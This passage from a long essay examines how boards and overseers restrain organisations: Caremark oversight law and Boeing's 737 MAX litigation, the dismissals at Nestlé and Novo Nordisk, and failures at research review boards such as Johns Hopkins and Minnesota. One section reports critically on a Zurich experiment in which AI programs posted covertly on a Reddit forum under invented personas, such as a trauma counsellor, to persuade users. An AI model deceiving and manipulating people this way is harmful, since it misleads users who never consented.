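Delaware courts now hold that directors breach this duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its warnings. Enron was an Oregon company, so this rule did not govern it. If it had, Enron's directors would probably have passed the first test because they had committees, annual reviews and approval forms, and a court would have had to ask whether they had knowingly ignored the warnings.

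The Caremark judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and shareholders have rarely won. They must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not just careless. Any money recovered belongs to the company, so shareholders who sue on its behalf must first ask the board to bring the case, or persuade the judge that the directors could not decide fairly because they were likely to be liable themselves. At that stage shareholders cannot yet demand evidence through the lawsuit, and they usually have only the board papers that the company has agreed or been forced to release.

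In June 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court made the claim somewhat easier to bring in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Its board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company said it had followed government food regulations, but the court held that this did not show the directors had tried to oversee safety. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

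### What Boeing's directors did not ask

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Within days, regulators around the world grounded the model.

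Boeing's shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed most of their case against the directors to continue. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, that the board had set up no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it had ignored warnings between the crashes. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports.

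At this stage of a case the judge assumes the allegations are true, and no trial ever tested them. But the shareholders had obtained hundreds of thousands of pages from Boeing, and Zurn inferred that if the papers showed no regular safety discussions, the board had not held any. No committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, and the full board had no set time for discussing safety. Managers decided when to mention it, and there was no established way for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors.

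This affected how the board responded to the Lion Air crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. When newspapers reported that Boeing had not told airlines about MCAS, he assured the directors that the plane was safe and that the reports were wrong. The directors first discussed the crash as a board almost four weeks after it, on an optional telephone call. In February 2019 the board considered an internal investigation and decided to wait until regulators had finished theirs. Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019, seven months after the second crash.

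The directors had just over four months between the crashes. They could have hired engineers who did not report to Muilenburg to explain how one sensor could bring down a plane. They could also have asked Boeing's own staff, who were already working on a software fix, how serious they thought the risk was until the fix was ready. By December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This estimate became public only a year later.

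The FAA kept the plane flying despite its own estimate, so better information might not have led Boeing's directors to ground it. The directors also faced some concealment. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and prosecutors said that senior management had not helped them. Grounding the plane would have stopped deliveries of Boeing's best-selling product after one unexplained crash. Unlike Enron's approvals in 1999, this was a full crisis, in which the board had weeks to decide on a very costly restraint. But the board never asked whether the plane should stop flying, so it never weighed that cost.

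### After the second crash

The board then moved faster. In April 2019 it set up a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed and built its planes, and by September it had a permanent safety committee and a new safety organisation inside the company. In October it removed Muilenburg as chairman, and on 23 December Boeing announced that he had resigned as chief executive. By then he had repeatedly missed his own forecasts for the plane's return, the head of the FAA had rebuked him for those forecasts, and Boeing had decided to halt production.

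The directors forced him out for good, but not until nine months after the second crash. As at General Motors, the board dismissed its chief executive only after the damage was obvious. He left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. His successor, David Calhoun, had been a Boeing director since 2009.

In November 2021 the directors agreed to settle the shareholders' case for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in early 2022. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, so the directors paid nothing. The settlement recovered about 1 per cent of the some $20 billion that the grounding cost Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or safety, to keep the roles of chairman and chief executive separate, and to appoint an ombudsperson for the employees who check its planes on the FAA's behalf.

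### Did liability change what boards do?

The Boeing ruling came after several others in which Delaware judges allowed similar claims. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product-safety disaster. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021), advised boards to check that their committees' duties and regular reports matched the main risks of the business. Another firm, Shearman & Sterling, drew attention to the same ruling in *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021).

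Liability is a less convincing explanation of what Boeing's own directors did. The Caremark rule was 22 years old when the Lion Air plane crashed, and the board still had no safety committee. It created one after the second crash, while the fleet was grounded and Congress was investigating, but before shareholders filed this lawsuit. The *Marchand* decision came out in June of that year and may have encouraged the directors, but they had many other reasons to act.

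The committee did not solve Boeing's safety problems either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, because Boeing workers had removed four bolts and never replaced them. Nobody died. A month later, experts convened by the FAA reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety. In 2025 American accident investigators blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers. Calhoun announced in March 2024 that he would leave, and the board's chairman did not stand for re-election. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer from outside Boeing, took over as chief executive that August. A board can receive regular safety reports and still not learn what is happening on the factory floor if the managers who write the reports don't know.

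Ten Enron directors paid $13 million of their own money toward a $168 million settlement with investors in 2005, and insurers covered the rest. Congress had already responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and banned most company loans to executives. The stock exchanges' rules on independent directors followed. The change in dismissals that Guo and Masulis traced to those rules is better evidence of changed conduct than anything in the Boeing record. But the rules changed who sat on boards and committees, so the result is weak evidence on whether the fear of lawsuits makes directors more watchful.

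In 2023, after the Boeing ruling, a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that company officers, as well as directors, have a duty to monitor, within their own areas of responsibility. But in March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal papers such as minutes and the materials given to the board. Shareholders can still point to minutes that never mention safety, as they did in the cases against Blue Bell and Boeing. But they will find it harder to obtain emails like those in which Muilenburg reassured his directors, and so to show what a board heard between meetings. The change also gives directors a reason to record every major risk in the minutes, whether or not they ask hard questions about it.

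## Nestlé and Novo Nordisk in 2025: removals that held

In autumn 2025 the board of Nestlé, the Swiss food company, dismissed its chief executive, and its chairman left soon afterwards. Weeks later, the foundation that holds most of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, forced out the company's chair and six other directors. Nobody has reversed either change. The Nestlé board had to establish something its chief executive denied, whereas the Novo Nordisk board and the foundation knew much the same facts and disagreed about how much of the board to replace.

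### Two inquiries at Nestlé

Laurent Freixe became chief executive of Nestlé in September 2024, after nearly four decades at the company. The board had just pushed out his predecessor, Mark Schneider. In May 2025 a complaint made through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting channel, alleged that Freixe was in a romantic relationship with a direct subordinate and had shown improper favouritism. Bloomberg's *Nestlé Chairman Faces Career-Defining Test on Cusp of Retirement* reports that Bulcke, the chairman, also received a forwarded letter about it.

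The allegation therefore reached people who did not work for Freixe. Employees' warnings at Enron and Boeing had not reached such people in time.

The board oversaw an internal investigation, which ended in early summer without finding evidence of the relationship. Freixe had denied it in a personal statement. Nestlé has not explained what the investigators checked, so it is hard to say whether they were careless or unlucky. Some of Freixe's colleagues seem to have known more than the investigators did. Swissinfo's *The meltdown at Nestlé*, a reprinted *Financial Times* article, reports that current and former executives called the relationship an "open secret" in management.

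The directors also had reasons not to investigate too closely. The share price had risen 30 per cent from its winter low by May, and Freixe was less than a year into a turnaround (Goswami 2025, *Nestlé's CFO acknowledges board waited to launch deeper CEO probe*). Dismissing him would have given Nestlé its third chief executive in three years and reflected badly on Paul Bulcke, who had a large part in choosing him. Nestlé said press speculation that Bulcke had shielded Freixe was false.

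Anna Manz, the finance chief, told investors in an interview that more complaints came in through Speak Up, with slightly different allegations and new information (quoted in Food Processing, *Multiple Complaints and Multiple Investigations Led to Nestle CEO Firing*, 2025). In July a Swiss financial blog, Inside Paradeplatz, published the first story about the affair. Around the start of August the board opened a second, broader investigation. Bulcke and Pablo Isla, the lead independent director, oversaw it with help from the outside law firm Bär & Karrer. This time the investigators confirmed the relationship, although Nestlé says Freixe denied it to the end.

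Nestlé (2025) announced Freixe's dismissal on 1 September, less than four months after the first complaint. He received no exit package. The same announcement named a permanent successor, Philipp Navratil, who had been running the Nespresso coffee business. Manz explained that the directors had already been comparing internal and external candidates because Freixe was 63. Fortune reported that some analysts doubted whether Navratil could revive a company whose shares had fallen by more than 40 per cent since early 2022. But Navratil's immediate appointment left no vacancy for Freixe's supporters, if he had any, to campaign over. The shares fell by up to 3.6 per cent the next day and recovered within days.

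### Was the relationship the real reason?

Several scholars of corporate governance suspect that boards use conduct rules to get rid of executives who have disappointed them. Ann Lipton of the University of Colorado told Goswami that she tends to assume there are other reasons in some of these cases. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University says in MacLellan (2025), *What the ousting of Nestlé's CEO shows about office romance today*, that a company that wants someone gone can audit expense reports until it finds a breach. In the same article, Guido Palazzo, a business ethicist at the University of Lausanne, notes that Freixe had married a woman he met at Nestlé and that the company kept promoting him. Palazzo thinks Freixe should never have become chief executive if Nestlé considered such behaviour unacceptable.

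The timing gives this suspicion some support. The share price recovered in the spring but fell over the summer to its lowest level since December 2016, so the directors had less to lose by dismissing Freixe in August than in May. But if the board was looking for a pretext, it already had one in May and did not pursue it very hard. It also kept his strategy after he left.

The Nestlé case is good evidence that a board can investigate a chief executive who lies to it, dismiss him and make the dismissal last. It is weaker evidence that a board will restrain the company itself, because Nestlé did not have to give up a product or any profit. By September, keeping Freixe might have harmed the company more than dismissing him, given the staff complaints and press coverage.

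### Why Nestlé's chairman left early

Bulcke had been Nestlé's chief executive for almost nine years before he became chairman in 2017, and he had overseen the selection of both Schneider and Freixe. At the annual meeting in April 2025, nearly 10 per cent of votes went against his re-election and another 5.4 per cent were abstentions (Storyboard18, 2025). In June the company announced that he would not stand again in 2026 and that Isla would succeed him.

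After the dismissal, shareholders asked why it had taken two inquiries to confirm what many managers apparently knew. Some, including Christopher Rossbach of the investment firm J. Stern & Co., wanted Isla to take over at once. The other directors could not have replaced Bulcke themselves. Under the Minder Initiative, which Swiss voters approved in 2013, only shareholders can appoint or dismiss a board's chair. Anyone who wanted him out before the next annual meeting therefore had to call a special meeting or persuade him to resign.

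On 16 September Nestlé said that Bulcke had decided to step down early and that Isla would become chairman on 1 October. Bulcke described this as speeding up a planned transition. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that he stepped aside once investors began to raise doubts. Their account is more believable, because the company had set a different date three months earlier. The board made him honorary chairman. Isla, whose career had been at the clothing company Inditex, is Nestlé's first independent chair since 2005.

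The result has lasted. In April 2026 shareholders approved all the board's proposals at the first annual meeting under Isla, according to Nestlé (2026). Freixe has disputed his dismissal, but the dispute is about money. He wants his 2025 bonus and the unvested shares he lost, according to Eastlake's (2026) *Former Nestlé CEO in legal dispute with Swiss food giant following sacking*. EFA News' *Nestlé, former CEO Freixe ruins the giant's Summer* reports that his lawyer says Nestlé removed him "without a hearing" and damaged his ability to continue his career, and that the two sides were in settlement talks before any lawsuit. If he won, Nestlé would pay more for the dismissal, but Navratil would still be chief executive.

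### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk has a different kind of overseer above its board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a Danish nonprofit that has no owners and spends its income on research grants and humanitarian work. It controls the company through its investment company, Novo Holdings, which owns all the A shares. These do not trade on any exchange, and each carries ten times as many votes as a B share, which the public can buy.

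The foundation owns about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital but holds about 77 per cent of the votes. It owns all the A shares, which make up about 24 per cent of the capital and carry ten votes each. The rest of its stake is in B shares, which carry one vote each. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the A shares, so no bidder can buy control of the company, and the other shareholders cannot outvote the foundation even if they all vote together.

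Foundations control several large Danish companies in a similar way. The idea is to give a company an owner that will neither sell it nor press for quick profits. As at OpenAI, a nonprofit controls a business, but the Novo foundation can replace directors through an ordinary shareholder vote that it is sure to win.

### The dispute over the board

Novo Nordisk's early lead in weight-loss drugs had shrunk as its American rival Eli Lilly won customers. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave after its share price had fallen by more than 53 per cent, as Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025) reported. Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a former chief executive of the company, began attending board meetings as an observer.

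The foundation and the board then disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping the rest for continuity, while the foundation wanted what the company's chair, Helge Lund, called "a more extensive reconfiguration". On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that they had not agreed and that, because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the board would call a special shareholder meeting to elect new directors. Lund, his vice chair and five directors whom the company described as independent would not stand for election.

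Sørensen complained that the board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing. Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026) reports that the outgoing directors defended their record at the meeting by citing a doubling of the company's market value. Both claims can be true, since the company had grown enormously before its share price collapsed.

Shareholders met online on 14 November and elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and two other directors, Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels. A fifth nominee, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn shortly before. The seven old directors left that day, and the number of directors elected by shareholders fell from eight to five.

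Some large investors did not support the change. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained, the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new directors, and ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had recommended abstaining, according to Particle's *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. Their main worry was that one person would chair both the company and its controlling owner. Their votes could not change the outcome, because the foundation would have won by 77 to 23 even if every other shareholder had opposed it.

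Sørensen replied at the meeting that he would look after the interests of all shareholders and wanted to hear the minority's views. According to Novo Nordisk, he also said he had two tasks, to support management in regaining the company's lead and to prepare the way for his successor.

Staff could not vote on the shareholders' nominees, but the four directors they had elected kept their seats. Employees also had more immediate worries than the board. In September the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, had announced plans to cut about 9,000 of the company's roughly 78,000 jobs.

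### Oversight or an owner's power?

This was arguably oversight, because the foundation's board does not work for Novo Nordisk's management. It judged that the company's directors were failing, told them so, and made the company do something the directors had proposed not to do. It acted within five months of the chief executive's departure. Jensen complained that boards react too late because nobody pushes them, but in this case the foundation pushed the board.

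But the foundation controls the company, and the seven people who left were the ones whose job was to check management on behalf of all shareholders. They disagreed with the foundation that had appointed them, saw that they could not win and gave up their seats before anyone voted. It would be misleading to count this as a success for independent oversight, because the result held only because the foundation wanted it and no one else could reverse it.

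The foundation also shares responsibility for the board it removed. Novo Nordisk's shareholders elect directors every year, and nobody could have won a seat without the foundation's votes. If the directors were too slow, the foundation, which Sørensen had chaired since 2018, had re-elected them during that time.

The new directors can check the chief executive at least as well as the independent directors could. Sørensen ran the company for 16 years and may ask harder questions than his predecessors. The new board's ability to check the foundation is more doubtful. Three of the five directors elected by shareholders have ties to the foundation: Sørensen chairs it, Kasim Kutay ran its investment company, and de Jong chaired Novonesis, another company it controls.

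The interests of the foundation and the other shareholders can conflict. In 2024 Novo Holdings bought Catalent, a company that makes drugs for other firms, and sold three of its factories to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion. The foundation was on both sides of that sale. There is no sign that the price was unfair, but the other shareholders rely on directors without ties to the foundation to make sure such prices are fair. The board now has fewer of these directors, and those who remain have seen colleagues leave after disagreeing with the foundation.

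Sørensen also took charge of the board's People and Governance Committee, which handles nominations. Guo and Masulis's results suggest that this matters in practice. Engels and a director elected by employees also sit on the committee.

The old directors' independence from the foundation had always been limited, however, since they needed its votes to keep their seats. The company lost a group willing to argue with its owner to the point of leaving. Sørensen still answers to the foundation's own board, and a Danish government agency supervises foundations of this kind, but the agency's task is to ensure they follow the law and their statutes, which does little for owners of B shares.

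The foundation had said that the new board would nominate two more candidates for the annual meeting in March 2026, besides Helena Saxon, whom it had already put forward. Sørensen was still chair at that meeting, where he spoke of the company's "renewed focus" and "strengthened competencies" (Novo Nordisk, 2026). In November 2026 the finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, accepted a job as head of the Lundbeck Foundation, a large shareholder in the drug company Lundbeck (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026).

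## Research review boards: Johns Hopkins, Minnesota and Zurich

The Novo Nordisk directors who disagreed with their controlling owner lost their seats. American law gives institutional review boards a stronger position than those directors had, because a university that wants federal money for research on people generally cannot overrule its board's refusal. In two of the best-known American failures, at Johns Hopkins and the University of Minnesota, the board did not try to refuse the study, and outsiders had to step in after someone died. In Zurich, an ethics committee saw the problem beforehand but could only give advice.

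### What a review board may do, and who supervises it

The university or hospital that carries out the research usually appoints the board. US federal rules require at least five members, including one whose main interests are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. Most of the others are doctors, researchers and staff at the institution. They are independent of the scientist who proposes a study but much less independent of the institution, which gets part of its income from research grants.

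The board examines a study's written plan, or protocol, and the form that volunteers sign. It may approve the study, require changes first or refuse it, under the federal rule reproduced in Kutztown University's *Review of Research*. The institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not, according to Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research*. The board can suspend or end a study that breaks the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm, according to eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*.

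If a study carries more than minimal risk, meaning more risk than people face in daily life, a majority of the review board's members must normally meet to discuss it, with at least one non-scientist present. One or two experienced members can approve many low-risk studies on their own, through a procedure called expedited review.

Two federal agencies supervise the boards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers tests of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, covers research that the department funds. Before an institution can receive that money for research on people, it must give the government an "assurance", a written promise to follow the rules. If OHRP suspends the assurance, the institution must stop all the federally funded research that the assurance covers.

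### Johns Hopkins: questions that never reached the researcher

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old technician at the Johns Hopkins Asthma and Allergy Center in Baltimore, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs resist asthma attacks. For the study, she inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium. Gitlin (2002) reported in *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* that she soon developed a cough, entered intensive care five days later and died on 2 June.

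Doctors used hexamethonium to treat high blood pressure in the 1950s and 1960s, and medical journals from those decades described lung damage in patients who took it. The FDA withdrew the drug in the 1970s and had never approved it for inhalation. *Death of a normal volunteer highlights problems with research review*, a 2002 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, reports that the lead investigator, Alkis Togias, searched a database and current textbooks but not the old journals. He found four studies of inhaled hexamethonium, with 20 participants in total. In one of these, from 1978, two volunteers had reacted badly, but the researchers blamed something else and left the reactions out of their published account.

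Even with complete reports, 20 people would have been too few to show that the drug was safe. A side effect that affects one person in 20 would be absent from more than a third of groups that size.

The review board at the university's Bayview hospital approved Togias's study in September 2000, although some of its members had asked sensible questions. FDA (2001) inspectors found in the board's files that two members had asked in writing about the drug's status with the FDA. One had asked how old the supply was and how anyone would check its strength, and another had asked why the researchers chose that dose. The files had no record of anyone sending these questions to Togias. Six members had noted that they never received the consent form, which called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not mention that inhaling it was experimental.

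The board's procedures made this kind of loss likely. A small subcommittee did most of the reviewing, and the full board then approved everything on its list in a single vote. At a meeting in January 2000, 12 members approved 41 items at once, including new studies, renewals and amendments.

Togias and the board also relied on each other, much as Enron's directors and auditors had. Hopkins told the government that the board had trusted Togias's information because it knew him as an experienced researcher. Togias's lawyer said Togias had trusted the board to tell him whether he needed the FDA's permission.

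Togias did not tell the board about the clearest warning. OHRP (2001) found that the first volunteer to inhale hexamethonium had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. Togias decided it was a cold and gave the drug to other people before the symptoms had cleared. Roche was the third volunteer. The researchers had also changed the solution and the equipment without asking for approval. The board could have suspended the study if it had known, but it relied on the researchers to tell it.

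### The suspension of research at Johns Hopkins

Hopkins's own inquiry admitted in July that the experiment had most likely killed Roche and that the board should not have approved the consent form. According to *Hospital halts research after volunteer's death*, the inquiry also concluded that the board should have asked Togias to get the FDA's opinion on the drug.

OHRP then sent five staff members and three outside experts to Baltimore for three days. They interviewed board members, read the files of more than 60 studies and listened to recordings of two meetings. They learned that the university's boards did not discuss most new studies at a full meeting, and that the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

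On 19 July, less than seven weeks after Roche's death, OHRP suspended the assurance that covered the medical school, the hospitals and several related institutions. Gitlin put the number of suspended studies at about 2,400, and California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that they had at least 15,000 participants. The order did not cover the School of Public Health or the university's main campus. Patients already in a trial could continue if that was in their interest, but researchers could not enrol anyone new without OHRP's permission, which it expected to give rarely.

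Hopkins received more federal research money than any other American institution, so the order was a crisis in the sense used here. The university called it "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing, and precipitous", and the dean of the medical school, Edward Miller, told reporters it was "draconian". Yet that same day Hopkins told its staff to stop the research. Bren (2001) reports in the FDA's magazine that Hopkins also agreed to suspend studies that the FDA regulated but the government did not fund.

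Two days later Hopkins submitted a plan to correct the failings, and on 22 July OHRP (2001) restored the assurance, with conditions. Low-risk studies could resume if a board had properly approved them, and riskier ones could resume if a full board had discussed and approved each one in the past year. All other studies had to wait for a new review at a full board meeting, and Hopkins had to report its progress every month.

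For many studies, the suspension lasted much longer than the three days people often cite. Bren wrote that OHRP had reinstated most studies by the end of those three days. That may be true of the total, since many studies were low-risk, but few of the riskier ones can have met the condition, because the full boards had seldom discussed them. Bor (2002), in *Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'*, reported in April 2002 that the boards expected to clear the backlog by the summer, about a year after the order.

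Hopkins created more boards, trained their members and, according to Time's *At Your Own Risk*, hired an outside board to evaluate new studies. In October 2001 OHRP (2001) praised the Bayview board's reviews since the suspension. It was less satisfied with the medical school's boards, although they knew that OHRP would read their minutes. One had let a researcher who was not a member add his study to the end of the agenda, and approved it although no member had seen the papers beforehand. Another had approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present, while its chair remarked, "I wish we had an oncologist here."

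OHRP contributed to the delay. It wrote to Hopkins in October 2000, two weeks after the Bayview board approved the hexamethonium study, to say that the boards' yearly reviews of continuing studies needed more substance. Hopkins answered in December, and OHRP had still not replied when its team arrived the following July. OHRP explained that it learned how little the full boards were doing only by visiting, because Hopkins's papers had not shown it.

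The suspension is strong evidence that oversight bodies sometimes restrain a powerful organisation in a crisis. OHRP stopped work at one of the leading medical institutions in the United States, and Hopkins complied while still objecting. But Hopkins had neither appointed nor paid for OHRP. The boards Hopkins appointed had approved the study without answers to their own members' questions.

Suspending an assurance is effective because it affects every researcher at an institution, most of whom have done nothing wrong. That also makes it hard to use, since patients in unrelated trials suffer too. Rangus (2001) called such measures "extremely rare" in *Human-subject research is well-scrutinized*. Duke University had a similar ban for four days in 1999.

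### Minnesota: eleven years from a death to a halt

In 2004 Dan Markingson, a young man with a psychiatric illness, killed himself while taking part in a University of Minnesota trial that compared antipsychotic drugs already on the market. He had joined the trial the day after a court ordered him to accept treatment. The trial's lead investigator, Stephen Olson, was also the psychiatrist who had supported that order in a written statement to the court. A patient in that position may well feel unable to refuse his doctor's offer of a place in a study.

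His mother, Mary Weiss, repeatedly warned that he was not getting better. According to *Who was Dan Markingson*, Minnesota's legislative auditor later found little evidence that the study team had adequately followed up her concerns.

The university reviewed the case in 2004 without reading his medical records, The Minnesota Daily reported. The FDA did its own review in 2005, and for years the university maintained that others had cleared it. Scientific American's *A Clinical Trial and Suicide Leave Many Questions*, a critical account, called the FDA's review "remarkably superficial" and the claim of exoneration not quite accurate. Carl Elliott, a bioethics professor at the university, kept asking for a new inquiry, and in October 2012 he also raised concerns about other psychiatric trials. The university did not open a new inquiry. The state legislature had already passed a law in 2009 restricting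 the enrolment of patients under such court orders in drug trials.

In December 2013 the university's Faculty Senate received a petition for an investigation of the death, but voted only for an outside review of current research practice. The university hired AAHRPP, a nonprofit that accredits research protection programmes, and AAHRPP recruited six specialists. AAHRPP had previously accredited the university, which could have compromised the review, but it handled only logistics such as travel and payment and did not see the specialists' drafts.

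Shortly before the report was due, the dean of the medical school told a radio interviewer that the matter "should be put to bed fairly soon". The review, published with AAHRPP's *A Prefatory Note on the Final Report* (2015), found that the university's review board had often examined research weakly and without enough expertise between 2011 and 2014. The reviewers had interviewed 53 people in a two-day visit and examined 20 studies involving patients who might be unable to give proper consent. They were also troubled that people widely described a few psychiatric researchers as creating a "culture of fear" around efforts to protect patients. The board's executive committee had set up two panels to investigate psychiatric research, and neither included a psychiatrist.

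The state legislature's auditor did examine Markingson's case and published his report on 19 March 2015. He found serious ethical problems and many conflicts of interest, but said nobody could know whether the trial had led to the suicide (Associated Press, 2015). The Minnesota Daily's *After scathing report, U halts drug trials* reported that he accused the university of making misleading statements about how thorough the earlier reviews had been. He recommended that the university stop enrolling patients in all psychiatric drug studies, and its president, Eric Kaler, suspended enrolment in some of them.

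The halt came eleven years too late for Markingson, and it probably did the university less harm than further public criticism would have. The review board could have refused or suspended the 2004 trial, or stopped Olson from recruiting a patient he was treating under a court order. The people who finally forced a change were either outside the university's control or, like Elliott and the Faculty Senate, professors whom its administrators could not easily ignore.

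The change led the University of Minnesota to work from June 2015 to December 2016 on a plan based on the outside review's 63 recommendations. Star Tribune's *Legislative auditor* reported that the university had barred doctors from combining the roles Olson had held. But the auditor's office was cautious about reforms still under way, calling them "just steps".

### Zurich: good advice that did not bind

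In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly tested whether AI could change users' minds. AI programs had posted more than a thousand comments over several months. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator called this deceptive impersonation.

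The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan a year earlier, in April 2024, and identified the experiment's main faults before it began. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and, as a university spokeswoman told Retraction Watch, advised the researchers to justify their method better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

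The researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users or moderators, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. They later argued that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible. The moderators said the researchers had switched partway through from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to each person, without going back to the committee. Togias had also changed his experiment without approval, but unlike the Zurich researchers, he was breaking a binding rule.

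A university spokesperson told the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025) that the committee's assessments were recommendations and that the researchers were responsible for the project. Swiss law requires an ethics committee's approval for medical research but not for an experiment on political persuasion. At an American university that applied the federal rules, such a study would have needed the review board's approval. The board might still have accepted the deception, since the rules let boards waive consent in some low-risk research.

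According to the moderators, the university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that after the experiment became public, Reddit prepared legal demands and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said that it would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities before experimenting on them.

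The experiment was already over by then. The researchers decided not to publish the paper under pressure from the forum, the press and Reddit's lawyers, and the committee's advice seems to have had little influence on that decision. The researchers could also have studied the question less intrusively. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without posting anything to its users.

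### How many boards would approve a bad study?

The Hopkins and Minnesota cases became famous because someone died, so they are weak evidence of how often boards fail. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a method that does not depend on scandals. Its investigators invented a company and a medical device, a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They proposed a study of the gel to three commercial review boards, which earn fees from the companies whose studies they review.

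Two boards refused the proposal, and members of both thought the product dangerous. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously without noticing that neither the company nor the device existed. Under pressure from the FDA, Coast soon stopped approving new studies and then closed. Three boards are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but because all three received the same proposal, the test recorded the refusals as well as the failure. It also showed a weakness in the system, since a company that two boards have turned away can pay a third.

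GAO's investigators then tested the federal office. They obtained an assurance for their imaginary company and registered a review board that did not exist. A real research company contacted this board about getting a study approved.

In a 2023 report, GAO counted about 2,300 review boards in the United States. OHRP did only three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133. If OHRP were responsible for all the boards, inspecting each one once at that rate would take more than 500 years. GAO also found that neither agency had settled on a way to measure how well boards protect people.

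OHRP has become weaker since then. The Department of Health and Human Services cut staff in 2025 and 2026, and in 2025 it disbanded the advisory committee whose recommendations on patients with impaired judgement Minnesota had adopted. At Hopkins, OHRP had held letters and reports for months, but it discovered how the boards worked only when eight people spent three days there. This suggests that a smaller office, though still able to suspend an assurance, will have fewer chances to discover problems that justify doing so.

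### Do boards do most of their work before approval?

Defenders of review boards reply that counting refusals and scandals misses most of the good boards do, which comes from changing studies before they start. A board may lower a dose, exclude people at special risk or rewrite a misleading consent form. Researchers, like company managers, may also drop plans they expect their overseers to refuse. Once a large drug trial is running, a separate data monitoring committee usually watches its results, so the review board has its greatest influence at the start.

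This argument is stronger for review boards than for company boards, whose influence usually leaves no record. Federal rules require a review board to record its reasons for demanding changes, and the researcher's original protocol and consent form ought to be on file with the approved ones. An outsider could compare the versions across many studies and judge whether the changes made volunteers safer or only altered the wording.

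The Hopkins files show why requests for changes alone would be poor evidence. In one study, a board member pointed out that the consent form did not mention pregnancy. The subcommittee passed this on to the investigator, who did not address it in her reply, and the full board approved the form unchanged in its single vote. OHRP was also concerned that the Hopkins boards sent approval letters before checking that researchers had made the requested changes.

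## Committees that can stop a drug trial: the Women's Health Initiative and Vioxx

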